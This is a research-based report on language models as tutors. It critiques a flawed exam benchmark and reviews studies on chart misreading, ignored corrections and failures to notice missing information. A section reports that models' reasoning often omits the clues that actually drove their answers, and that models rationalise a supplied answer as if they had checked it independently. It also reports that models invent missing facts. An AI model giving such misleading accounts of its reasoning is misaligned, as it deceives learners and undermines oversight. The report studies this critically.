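The first version has similar swings. GPT-4o scored 31.7% on SAT algebra when the prompt included solved examples and 78.2% with tree-of-thought prompting. Yet on GRE questions that ask which of two quantities is larger, its score fell from 56.7% with chain-of-thought to 40.7% with tree-of-thought. A student typing in a homework question couldn't know which wording suits which problem. A tutoring company could add the instructions for them, but it would first have to know the type of question.

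Tang and colleagues tried something similar, choosing among the three standard prompts according to the type of question. The average score on 2,000 questions rose only from 71.2% to 73.8%. The large gains in the table are therefore concentrated in the question types where the original scores were very low.

### Problems with the test itself

The strongest reason to doubt the low scores is that some are worse than guessing. A GMAT Data Sufficiency question has five options, so someone who picks at random gets 20% right on average. With 400 questions, the standard deviation of that score is

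√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. GPT-5's lowest score, 13.5%, is more than three standard deviations below guessing. In the first version of the paper, all six models scored below 20% when the prompt showed them solved examples, and Gemini scored 9.0%.

A model that can't solve the questions should still get about 20% of them right by guessing. Random errors in the answer key would also pull its score towards 20%. A model would score well below that only if it tends to pick particular wrong options or fails to give answers the scoring program can read. For example, a model that guessed at random but gave no readable answer to a third of the questions would score about 13%.

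One possible explanation is that the published settings include an instruction to stop the output at the first line break. A model told to reason in numbered steps may put its first step on the first line, and the program would then cut it off long before the answer. The settings also limit every output to 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, which is enough for a short answer but may not be for a model that explores several branches of a hard problem.

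The settings alone don't show how often outputs were cut off. Scores above 90% on other question types suggest that the line-break rule did not apply everywhere, or that models answered those questions on one line. The list of settings may also be wrong. It gives one temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), but the main results cover five. It also lists self-consistency, in which a model solves the question several times and the most common answer is chosen, where the results list a prompt with solved examples.

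Then there are the questions. Tang and colleagues write that they checked every one by hand for correctness, but one of their sample SAT questions has no correct option. It asks for the solution of

(2x − 3) / (x + 1) = 4

Multiplying both sides by x + 1 gives 2x − 3 = 4x + 4, so 2x = −7 and x = −7/2. That answer is not among the options, which are 7, −7, 7/3, −7/3 and "no solution exists". A model that solves the equation correctly will either get no mark or pick an option that contradicts its solution.

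One sample GRE vocabulary question asks for two words that complete "Her lecture was so _____ that many students struggled to stay awake," but three of the options fit: soporific, tedious and monotonous. In another example, the sentence has one blank but the options are pairs of words. Tang and colleagues fault GPT-5 for choosing "respectful – insulting" over "conciliatory – harsh", although "respectful" fits the blank well.

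A handful of samples is too few to show how many of the 10,576 questions are faulty, but the samples were presumably chosen to show the benchmark at its best. Flaws of this kind lower the score of a model that reasons correctly. But the human testers answered the same questions, so faulty questions alone would not explain why the humans did so much better on the GMAT.

Some of the reported results also contradict one another. In the significance tests, people beat the models on GRE Data Interpretation (p < 0.001), but in the main table several models outscore people on the same questions. The baselines in the prompt experiment are supposed to come from that table, but those for GRE text completion don't match it. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout on individual reasoning steps. Its new score on GRE numeric questions is 38.1% in the text but 45.6% in the accompanying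 table.

Models may have seen some of the practice questions in training, but that would raise their scores, so Tang and colleagues conclude that their negative results are conservative. This is unconvincing because two other likely sources of error, cut-off outputs and questions without a correct option, lower scores.

### Comparing the two versions

With chain-of-thought prompting, nearly every score that can be compared fell slightly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3 Opus. The scores should have risen, since each new model came out more than a year after the one it replaced.

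| Question type | GPT-4o, first version | GPT-5, revision | Claude 3 Opus, first version | Claude Sonnet 4, revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMAT Integrated Reasoning | 17.9% | 16.0% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| GMAT Problem Solving | 33.3% | 31.1% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| GRE numeric entry | 35.3% | 33.9% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| SAT algebra | 55.6% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| SAT data analysis | 83.0% | 78.2% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
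| GRE reading | 89.0% | 87.1% | 70.6% | 69.3% |

The prompt experiment allows this comparison for 11 question types, excluding GRE text completion, whose baselines don't match. On all 11, GPT-5 scores below GPT-4o, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores below Claude 3 Opus, by 0.9 to 2.7. Harder questions or stricter marking probably don't explain the lower scores, because GPT-4V appears in both versions and its scores are identical on all 11.

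GPT-5's lowest scores on the two worst GMAT question types are 11.8% and 13.5%, identical to GPT-4o's lowest scores in the first version.

Models from different generations would not normally follow each other this closely. A setup that held every model back in the same way could produce a similar pattern, as could a mix-up of results between the paper's versions. The timing data are inconclusive. The statistics for Gemini 2.5 in the revision match those for "Gemini-Pro" in the first version to three decimals, though the two names may refer to the same model. GPT-5's statistics differ from GPT-4o's, which suggests that the team at least ran GPT-5 afresh. Whatever the cause, these figures are very weak evidence of how good GPT-5 was, and even weaker evidence about its successors.

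### An earlier GMAT test with much higher scores

The GMAT scores also differ greatly from those in an older test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the GMAT*, Ashrafimoghari, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) gave seven models three official practice exams through the exam's own website. They provided no solved examples or instructions on how to reason. They used only the text-based parts that count towards the total score, so they left out Integrated Reasoning.

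GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, averaged 85.1%. The older GPT-4 got 74.1% and Claude 2.1 got 72.1%. Google's PaLM 2 had the lowest score of the seven models, 50.7%.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.6% on Problem Solving, the GMAT's standard mathematics questions. GPT-5, which is nearly two years newer, scored between 26% and 54% on the same type of question in ESTBOOK. GPT-4V, a close relative of GPT-4 Turbo, scored at most 41.2% on these questions in ESTBOOK's first version.

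The older test was small. Three exams contain 93 quantitative questions, and only some of those are Problem Solving, so the 84.6% could easily be off by ten points either way. An error of that size would still be far too small to close the gap. Easier questions don't seem to explain the gap either, because the official website sets harder questions after correct answers. ESTBOOK may contain some unusually hard practice problems, since part of it comes from preparation websites, but they would have to be very hard to make a newer model fail on half or more of them.

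Models may have memorised publicly available practice exams, so Ashrafimoghari and colleagues included paid exams that were not public. They found a negligible difference between scores on the free and paid exams. Later results are consistent with theirs, including GPT-5.2's full marks on the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam for science applicants.

Integrated Reasoning has no such comparison. The only evidence that GPT-5 could do much better than 20% on those questions is ESTBOOK's own result with the table-matching prompt, which any faults in the benchmark's questions and scoring would also affect.

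### Which findings hold up?

ESTBOOK appears to have no published rerun or reply. A rerun with a current model, full-length outputs and a corrected answer key would settle most of these doubts, and it would cost little for the 740 questions in the two worst GMAT types. Until someone does it, these scores give little support to the claim that even the strongest models are unready to tutor, and none if the claim is about the models of late 2026.

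The broader pattern is more believable than the individual numbers. Models did much better on reading and grammar than on questions that required connecting text with a table and then calculating. This pattern appears in both versions and in models from several companies. The size of the gap is doubtful. Results on Humanity's First Exam show that it has since almost disappeared for typed mathematics in the best models, but separate evidence is needed for tables and charts.

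ESTBOOK also offers limited evidence on whether response time or question difficulty can warn students of a wrong answer. On SAT and TOEFL questions, Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between the time models took on correct and incorrect answers. That doesn't prove there is no difference, but students should not assume a quick answer is more reliable. On GRE text completion, GPT-4V got about 90% of one-blank questions and 86% of three-blank questions right, while human testers did markedly worse as the questions got harder. Here too, difficulty for people was a poor guide to where a model makes mistakes.

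Tang and colleagues report how much each model's average score varied over five runs, and for GPT-5 the standard deviation was mostly between one and three points. They don't report how many questions each model answered correctly in all five runs, so readers learn less about reliability than they could have. The researchers also suggest that students can learn from a model's inconsistent answers by comparing its explanations with a reference solution. That seems sensible for students with an answer book, but much less so for those who turned to the model because they had no explanation.

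Their most important point, that answering questions correctly is a different skill from tutoring, does not depend on the scores, and better-targeted tests support it. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but had trouble applying principles of good teaching. *CogBench* (2026) covers 2,100 mathematics questions, each with several valid solutions that call for different levels of knowledge. The 11 models tested often got the answer right but did not consistently explain it at the level requested.

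## Do models misread tables, charts and photographed work?

Models do misread tables, charts and photographed work, though apparently less than in 2025. ESTBOOK's scores on tables are too doubtful to show how often, but other researchers have tested models on school figures, phone photographs and exam pages, and examined the wrong answers to find their causes. The best models of late 2026 copy printed text well and answer most questions about ordinary charts. They are still poor at estimating values that aren't printed on a chart, unless they can crop the picture and run code.

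### How one wrong column gives a believable answer

Suppose a worksheet has this table of pupils who walk to school:

| 2024 | | 2025 | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boys | Girls | Boys | Girls |
| 12 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

The question is by what percentage the number of girls fell. A model that receives the table as a picture has to do five things:

1. Find the cells, so that it reads four separate numbers in the bottom row.
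2. Tie each number to its row and column headings. The 9 belongs to "Girls" and also to "2025".
3. Keep the units. If the caption said "per cent of pupils", the share of girls who walk would have halved, but their number might not have.
4. Pick the two values that the question needs, 18 and 9.
5. Calculate the fall.

(18 − 9) / 18 = 50%

Two-level headings make the second step harder. "2025" covers two columns but appears only once, so the model has to work out from its position how far it reaches. Turning the table into text does not remove the problem. In the version above, "2025" stands over the boys' column, and the space over the girls' column is empty. A model that picks the adjacent column takes 15 instead of 9:

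(18 − 15) / 18 ≈ 17%

The explanation might then read: "The number of girls fell from 18 to 15. That is a drop of 3, and 3 out of 18 is about 17%." A learner who checks this will find that the method and arithmetic are right. The only mistake is the claim that 15 girls walked to school in 2025. An answer of 170% would make most people look again, but 17% is an unremarkable change, both numbers are in the table, and the explanation is fluent, so the learner has no reason to. To notice the mistake, the learner has to trace the table column up through both headings, which is probably the skill the exercise was meant to teach.

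Charts add a measuring problem, because many of them don't print their values. If a bar ends a distance h above a gridline with value a, and the gridlines are a distance H apart and worth s each, the bar stands for

a + s × h / H

If a chart's gridlines are 20 units apart, a bar that ends three quarters of the way from 20 to 40 stands for 35. A model that takes the gridlines to be 10 units apart would read it as 27.5. It would probably misread the other bars in the same way, so its readings could look consistent and all be wrong.

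### How much of the failure is misreading?

Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, tested six models on 376 middle-school mathematics problems whose figures contain information missing from the text. Three of the models (o4-mini, o3 and Grok 4) were reasoning models, which, like o1, work at length before answering. Each model tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without it.

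| Model | Single-try accuracy | Every-time accuracy, three tries | Abstained with the figure | Abstained without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 58% | 47% | 11% | 96% |
| o3 | 54% | 44% | 19% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 35% | 16% | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 30% | 13% | 97% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34% | 27% | 7% | 95% |

The figures for answering correctly every time come from counts that Croteau and Heffernan published. By those counts, o4-mini, the best of the six, failed all three tries on 32% of the problems. Numerical answers had to match exactly, so a slightly different reading from a graph counted as wrong, which may have lowered the scores somewhat.

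All six models nearly always abstained when the figure was missing, as a tutor should. But the answer form had a field for whether the problem was solvable, which a student's message wouldn't have. A missing figure is also easier to notice than a misreading. When the figure was present, every model except Grok 4 gave wrong answers more often than it abstained.

To find out why models failed, Croteau and Heffernan examined the 83 problems that only reasoning models or only the other models had solved. Reasoning models had solved 68 of these. The researchers looked at one failed solution for each of the 68, and in 58 of them (85%) the model had misread the figure. This probably overstates the share of misreading among all failures, because the sample excluded problems that every model failed. Only one researcher coded the solutions.

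Other estimates are lower. Ga and Chang (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, attributed 43% of 36 wrong answers on an Earth science exam to perception errors. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MATHREAL*, collected 2,000 school mathematics questions photographed with phones and tested 40 multimodal models on 480 of them. They examined 100 failures from each of two leading models and found that misread text and figures caused 40% to 50%, and faulty reasoning more than a third.

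With partial credit, the best model on these photographs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, scored only 53.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.1%, GPT-4o 23.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 14.7%.

Misreading does not explain all of the low scores. Feng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which takes only text, on questions and figure descriptions that people had written out for it. It scored 53.8%, about the same as the best model working from the photographs. So either the questions were hard for 2025 models even when read perfectly, or the automatic marking was strict.

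Reading was clearly the main obstacle for Grok 4. It scored 5.4% from the photographs alone and 57.7% when it also received the correct text of the question. Adding a description of the figure did not improve its score further, which suggests that it mostly had trouble reading the photographed words. That would also explain why it did much better in Croteau and Heffernan's test, where the words were already typed.

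### Right answers from misread figures

Croteau and Heffernan found that models misread figures even when they answered correctly. This happened in 15 of the 68 successful solutions they examined from reasoning models and in 8 of the 15 from the other models. In the walking example, a model that misreads 15 as 9 will still correctly state that the number of girls fell. Its answer is marked correct, but a student who reads its explanation learns a wrong number. Scores on questions with figures therefore overstate how well models read the figures.

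Models sometimes give explanations that don't use the figure. One question in Ga and Chang's test required the reader to check on a graph whether rock crosses its melting curve as pressure drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o didn't check the graph. They relied on the general fact that rising rock can melt when pressure falls, and chose the wrong option. Ga and Chang call this "process hallucination". A learner would find the error hard to spot because the general fact is true and is in the textbook.

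Plain misreadings were more common. On another question, Gemini 2.5 Flash placed a point at 60° latitude when it was at 45°. GPT-4o reversed the bright and dark areas of a satellite image. The percentages are rough, because the sample is small and Ga and Chang developed their error categories with help from Gemini, one of the models tested. The individual examples are easier to trust, since anyone with the exam paper can check them.

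### Photographs and crowded pages

Feng and colleagues found cleaner versions of the images for 175 of their questions and tested the models on both versions. With the cleaner images, Llama 4 Maverick scored 12.0 percentage points higher and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, scored 11.8 points higher. These are large gains for models that scored below 20% on the photographs, but image quality does not explain most of their failures.

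Rotation hurt some models especially badly. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's strict score, which gives no partial credit, by about 25 points and Doubao-seed-1.6's by about 20, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was largely unaffected. Each of these figures must rest on few questions, since Feng and colleagues divided 175 questions among fourteen kinds of interference. Still, it is worth turning a photo upright, since this takes a student only a second.

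Handwritten answers and marks on a figure slightly helped two of the strongest models, probably because they pointed to the important part or gave away some of the solution. One Doubao model scored higher on sharp phone photos than on the clean versions. Feng and colleagues suspect that ByteDance trained it on many such photos. If they are right, models do poorly on photographs mostly because they were trained on too few, and the models should improve as companies add more.

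How much of a page the model receives can matter more than image quality. Ga and Chang tested models on the 20 Earth science questions from the November 2024 Korean entrance exam, using pages converted directly from the official file. They gave the models whole pages, then single questions cropped from those pages, and then typed text with each picture as a separate file. The scores are shares of the 50 available points.

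| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole page | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| One question at a time | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Typed text, separate pictures | 20% | 22% | 68% |

Each question has five options, so guessing would earn about 20% on average. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with guessing under all three conditions, so their small gains mean very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score doubled when it received one question at a time, so it could evidently answer many questions that it got wrong on a full page. Some of the full-page mistakes were drastic. GPT-4o explained a question about meteorites when the actual question was about the light of galaxies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash explained one about melting rock salt when the actual question was about melting rock.

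Claude Opus 5.5 also worked from page images when it got a perfect score on the 2026 exam. The subjects were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but the best current models apparently have much less trouble with crowded pages.

There is also some evidence that models do worse when pictures look unfamiliar. *MDK12-Bench* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) altered the images in school exam questions by adding borders or specks, inverting the colours or redrawing them in another style. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 40.9%. But the paper also reworded questions and turned some multiple-choice questions into other formats, which makes guessing harder, so the altered images account for only part of the fall. The models tested are all old now.

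### What the models of late 2026 can read

Models' scores on chart questions have risen quickly. CharXiv is a test built from 1,000 charts in research papers. Each chart comes with four questions about its basic elements and one that requires reasoning, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. On the reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 47.1% in 2024 and people scored 80.5%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 81.4%, according to a table of Google's results that Kellogg (2025) reproduced on Bluesky. A month later, OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

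These numbers depend on how the company runs the test. OpenAI described its result as an improvement of more than 8% over GPT-5.1 Thinking, which would put the older model at about 80%, but Google's table lists GPT-5.1 at 69.5%. Differences in effort settings or tools could produce a gap of that size, so a lead of a few points on such a test is weak evidence of which model reads charts better.

More recent tests show that models still struggle with charts that professionals use. Surge AI, a company that makes data for training and testing models, built Chartography from such charts, including candlestick charts, wind roses and contour maps. Models must estimate unlabeled values and follow overlapping lines. The best model scored 45% in Surge AI's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a similar score without tools. It also covers GDP.pdf,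 Surge AI's test of long professional documents, and OfficeQA Pro, a test on tables in old US Treasury bulletins. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once, at low effort, on several text-reading tasks.

| Material and task | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in images: copy it out | GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% |
| Text in images: give a single value | GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |
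| GDP.pdf: combine facts from long documents | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% |
| Chartography, without tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% |
| Chartography, with cropping and code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% |
| OfficeQA Pro, from extracted text | Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% |
| OfficeQA Pro, from page images | Claude Fable 5 | 57.9% |

Rows can be compared fairly only within the same test, because the tests differ too much in difficulty and marking. The two Roboflow rows resemble the walking example. A model can copy nearly all the text in an image correctly and still give the wrong number when asked for one particular value. Higher effort might raise the lower figure.

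The OfficeQA scores come from two different set-ups. Databricks, the company behind the test, had Claude Fable 5 read the pages as images. Anthropic gave extracted text to Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, and let it use code. So the nine-point gap doesn't come only from reading, but Anthropic reports that every model scores substantially lower when working from the raw pages. A third of the answers were wrong even with the text already extracted, so finding the right table and calculating from it still seem hard when the collection is large, though a single worksheet is much easier.

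Counting was another weak point earlier this year. In Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed 7 of 9 document tasks but only 3 of 10 object-counting tasks. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the newer models' trouble with counting on Humanity's First Exam.

*ChartMuseum* (2025) offers a possible explanation for this pattern. On artificial charts with questions that could be answered only by looking, the models' accuracy fell sharply as the charts became more crowded, while people's accuracy did not. The models did worst where the visual reasoning was hard to put into words. For example, the height of an unlabelled point between two gridlines is harder to put into words than a printed label.

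Models have therefore improved most at reading printed words and ordinary charts. They still have difficulty measuring values and counting objects without tools. Progress on photographed homework is harder to judge because the newer scores above come mostly from clean files, which don't show how far models have closed the gap that Feng and colleagues found. Judging a student's handwritten solution is a further problem.

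### What helps

Claude Fable 5.1's failures on Chartography fell by about three quarters when it had tools to crop the image, enlarge parts of it and run code on it. Code can presumably measure h and H in pixels, which a model otherwise has to estimate. The test combined cropping with code, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic also found that using tools on the image could be much cheaper than having the model think for longer. On GDP.pdf, the same tools made no difference (85.1% with them), probably because those tasks depend more on comparing passages than on measuring.

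A student can crop a picture too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the Earth science paper suggest that sending one question at a time is a good habit, and it also keeps the service from shrinking the important part along with the rest of the page. The crop has to include the headings, though. If it showed only the bottom row of the walking table, the model would have the numbers 12, 18, 15 and 9 but no way to tell what each one refers to.

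Writing the table out before calculating deals with the headings:

| Year | Group | Pupils who walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Boys | 12 |
| 2024 | Girls | 18 |
| 2025 | Boys | 15 |
| 2025 | Girls | 9 |

Each number now has both its headings beside it. A student can check four lines against the worksheet in a few seconds, which is much easier than finding a wrong column in a paragraph of explanation. ESTBOOK's large gains from an instruction to match text to the table also suggest that this approach helps, though its scores may be unreliable. Croteau and Heffernan similarly recommend that tutoring systems make the model state what it sees in the figure before it starts the algebra, although they did not test this.

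Having a model write out the question before answering helps only if the model reads reasonably well, because a faulty transcription gives it a wrong version of the question to work from. When Feng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this, its score rose from 51.1% to 59.3%, and to 61.9% when it also described the figure. For Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, the same steps lowered the score from 16.5% to 15.6% and then to 13.5%.

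Calculating with code makes the arithmetic dependable but doesn't correct a misread table. Given 18 and 15, a program will return 16.67% whether or not the model read those numbers correctly. The best models now rarely make mistakes in typed arithmetic, so code adds little for a simple table like this one.

Printed totals allow another check. If the worksheet gave a total of 24 for 2025, a model that misread the 9 as an 8 would get 23 and could detect the mismatch. But if it swapped the 2025 figures for boys and girls, the sum would still be 24, and it would have to recheck the headings to find the error.

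## Do models use the clues they are given, and notice when one is missing?

A model can read every word and number on a worksheet correctly and still fail to use them all. Suppose a student types, "Pens cost £3 each, and members get £2 off the total. Ali is a member and buys 4. What does he pay?" The answer is £10. A model that answers £12 has overlooked a clue, the discount. If the student points out the discount and the model answers £12 again, it has failed to act on a correction. Now suppose the student adds "my friend got £10", and the model answers £10 because of the friend but gives a calculation as its reason. The answer is right, but the explanation is misleading because the model used a clue without saying so.

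People often call all of these "ignoring hints", but they have different causes, and a student needs a different defence against each.

### Overlooked clues and irrelevant details

A good way to test whether a model overlooks clues is to add one clue to a task and change nothing else. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 414 tasks in school mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool use. In one example, a customer buys 4 bags and the total is $300. In another version of the message, the customer considers buying 2 bags and then decides against it. The answer is still $300, but the model has to notice the words that cancel the change.

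Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% on the plain tasks to 84.2% when the message included a rejected change. Accepted changes caused trouble too. Models scored 90.9% when the message simply stated the new number, and 85.1% when it stated the old number and then replaced it. These are the results on the mathematics problems for four of the newer models:

| Model | Plain problem | Change considered and rejected | New number stated directly | Old number replaced by new |
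| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 89.3% | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 84.5% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.1% | 93.2% | 97.1% | 94.2% |

With only about 100 mathematics problems, a gap of a few points for one model could be chance, but all four models did worse in both comparisons. Most are small, fast models of the kind free services tend to use. Students who think aloud write messages very much like the ones in these tests.

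A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat an irrelevant detail as a clue. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant facts to school mathematics problems in Bengali. Accuracy fell most for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much. The most damaging facts were about related people or things, such as how many pens Ali's sister bought. The models were small and open, and Bengali has relatively little training text, so the drops are probably much larger than a student would see with a leading model in English.

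*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined how much weight a small reasoning model gave to each part of a problem. One arithmetic problem begins "You have a cat and a dog", then gives a 46% probability that the animals weigh certain amounts. The model gave the irrelevant sentence far more weight when it got such problems wrong than when it got them right. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the extra numbers were misleading the model.

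Longer reasoning doesn't reliably keep models from being distracted by irrelevant details, at least in pictures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models generally mentioned distracting parts of the image more often, especially in their wrong answers, where they tended to treat the distraction as evidence. Worksheets for younger children often have many decorative pictures, so cropping these out before sending a photo may help a little.

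### Corrections that don't work

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fix their mistakes when someone points them out, as a student might, but under conditions much better than a student could offer. A model tried a problem. If it was wrong, a second model that had the correct answer, and often the full solution, explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

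The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. Jiang and colleagues also classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. Between 63% and 100% of these failures happened because the model did not use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether extended thinking was on. The rest mostly came from poor feedback. These percentages cover only the unsolved problems, which may be very few on the easier tests.

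Models sometimes repeat answers they have been told are wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth try, even if it learned nothing else from the feedback. But when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!", Llama 4 Maverick had answered only about 86% of questions correctly after ten rounds. On roughly one question in seven, it must have kept choosing rejected options or given no readable answer. Jiang and colleagues saw this on other multiple-choice tests too, where models often kept returning to one or two rejected options.

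The researchers could not find the cause. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more likely to stick to it, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of steps in the problem made a clear difference. Scores improved somewhat when the researchers had the model generate 25 answers and discarded any it had already tried, but still fell short of the target.

More detailed feedback helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback explained its mistake, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. Feedback from a student who needs a tutor is usually closer to the second kind. The student may know that the model's answer differs from the one at the back of the book, but can seldom say which step went wrong.

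A newer, more encouraging study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), asked models to improve faulty replies, with and without a comment from a user.

| Replies | Model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors added on purpose | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Errors added on purpose | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Natural errors | Large | 70% | 89% |
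| Natural errors | Small | 26% | 53% |

The two studies are compatible because Jiang and colleagues measured the errors that remained after a model had repeatedly failed at hard problems, while many of the errors in the newer study were planted in replies that a model could otherwise get right. Most corrections of ordinary homework mistakes probably work now, particularly with a large model. But if the model has failed twice, a third attempt at the same correction is probably not a good use of the student's time.

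*In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes models that, when corrected, spoil a part of the answer that was right, or fix the mistake and then make a new one in a later step. A student who corrects one step therefore needs to reread the others. Students' corrections are also sometimes wrong, so a tutor that accepted all of them would agree with some mistakes.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

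To test whether a model's reasoning mentions the clues it used, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the clue probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models with several kinds of planted clue and found that their written reasoning usually left out the clues they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a clue it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

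Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but many apps hide or shorten it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that this thinking reflects a model's real reasons better than the answer does. A developer who can read the thinking may therefore learn about a clue that a student who sees only the answer would miss.

An explanation that leaves out the clue isn't necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the clue. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument that does support the answer. The supporting experiments used small models, but the point applies to any model.

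For a student, the risk is greatest when the message already contains the expected answer. A photo may include the answer key, or the student may write "I think it's 5.5". The model can then work backwards from that answer and give an explanation that looks like an independent check. If the key has a misprint, the student may receive a convincing derivation of a wrong answer. A student can get a real check by leaving the expected answer out and comparing afterwards.

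### When is the information enough?

So far the necessary clue was always there. A tutor also has to notice when it isn't, which is the skill that the GMAT's Data Sufficiency questions test. Here is one:

Is x greater than 5?

(1) 2x > 10

(2) x² > 25

Dividing both sides of the first statement by 2 gives x > 5, so the answer is certainly yes. The second statement allows either x > 5 or x < −5. Both 6 and −6 satisfy it, since each has a square of 36, but only 6 is greater than 5. So the correct choice among the exam's five options is that statement (1) alone is sufficient but statement (2) alone is not.

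*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers any question: it is answerable only if the available information supports exactly one answer. The first statement is answerable because the information supports only "yes", while the second is not because the information supports both "yes" and "no". If the statement were x < 3, the question would also be answerable, because the information would support only "no".

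If x is the length of a table, it can't be negative, and the second statement becomes sufficient. So a tutor has to check whether another reading of the facts would lead to a different answer, rather than look for the usual pattern of a question with a piece missing. Without that context, a model that takes only the positive square root of 25 will wrongly answer that both statements are sufficient. Students make the same mistake, and this model would tell them they were right.

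ESTBOOK's very low scores on these questions are too doubtful to show how good models are at them, but recognising when information is missing matters well beyond the GMAT. Examiners check their questions, so nearly all are complete, while students leave out the figure, the units or half of the question. A student might ask, "A car goes at 60 for 45 minutes, how far does it get?" The answer is 45 kilometres if the speed is in kilometres per hour, but 162 kilometres if it is in metres per second. A car is unlikely to go that fast for 45 minutes, so a good tutor could reasonably assume kilometres or miles per hour, provided it says so. But if the student asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 8 and forgets the height, the tutor has to ask for it, because no assumption is reasonable.

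### Do models decline to answer, or ask?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that included more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A reply counted as abstention if it expressed doubt, added a caveat or pointed out what was missing, so a model did not have to refuse outright.

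The models' success at abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of them reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but got no better at abstaining, and sometimes got worse.

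The likely reason is how developers train these models. A common method rewards the model when its final answer matches the correct one. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for declining to answer, so it learns to invent a missing fact and carry on. This is a problem in a tutor because the student may not notice that the fact was invented.

AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1, but Gu and colleagues found much the same problem in 2026. The models they tested solved most complete problems correctly but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. They often recognised that information was missing and answered anyway. Even after some training on problems with missing facts, an open Qwen model recognised 77.8% of the incomplete problems in its reasoning but abstained on only 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err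 Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to say when it can't.

Models in Croteau and Heffernan's study abstained far more often when a figure was missing, but the answer form asked them whether the problem was solvable. This suggests that models can often tell that something is missing if they are asked to check, but tend not to check on their own. Other results fit this explanation. In AbstentionBench, telling models when not to answer made them abstain more often without causing many needless refusals. Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question was answerable before solving it. After this training, the models abstained nearly every time they had noticed a gap.

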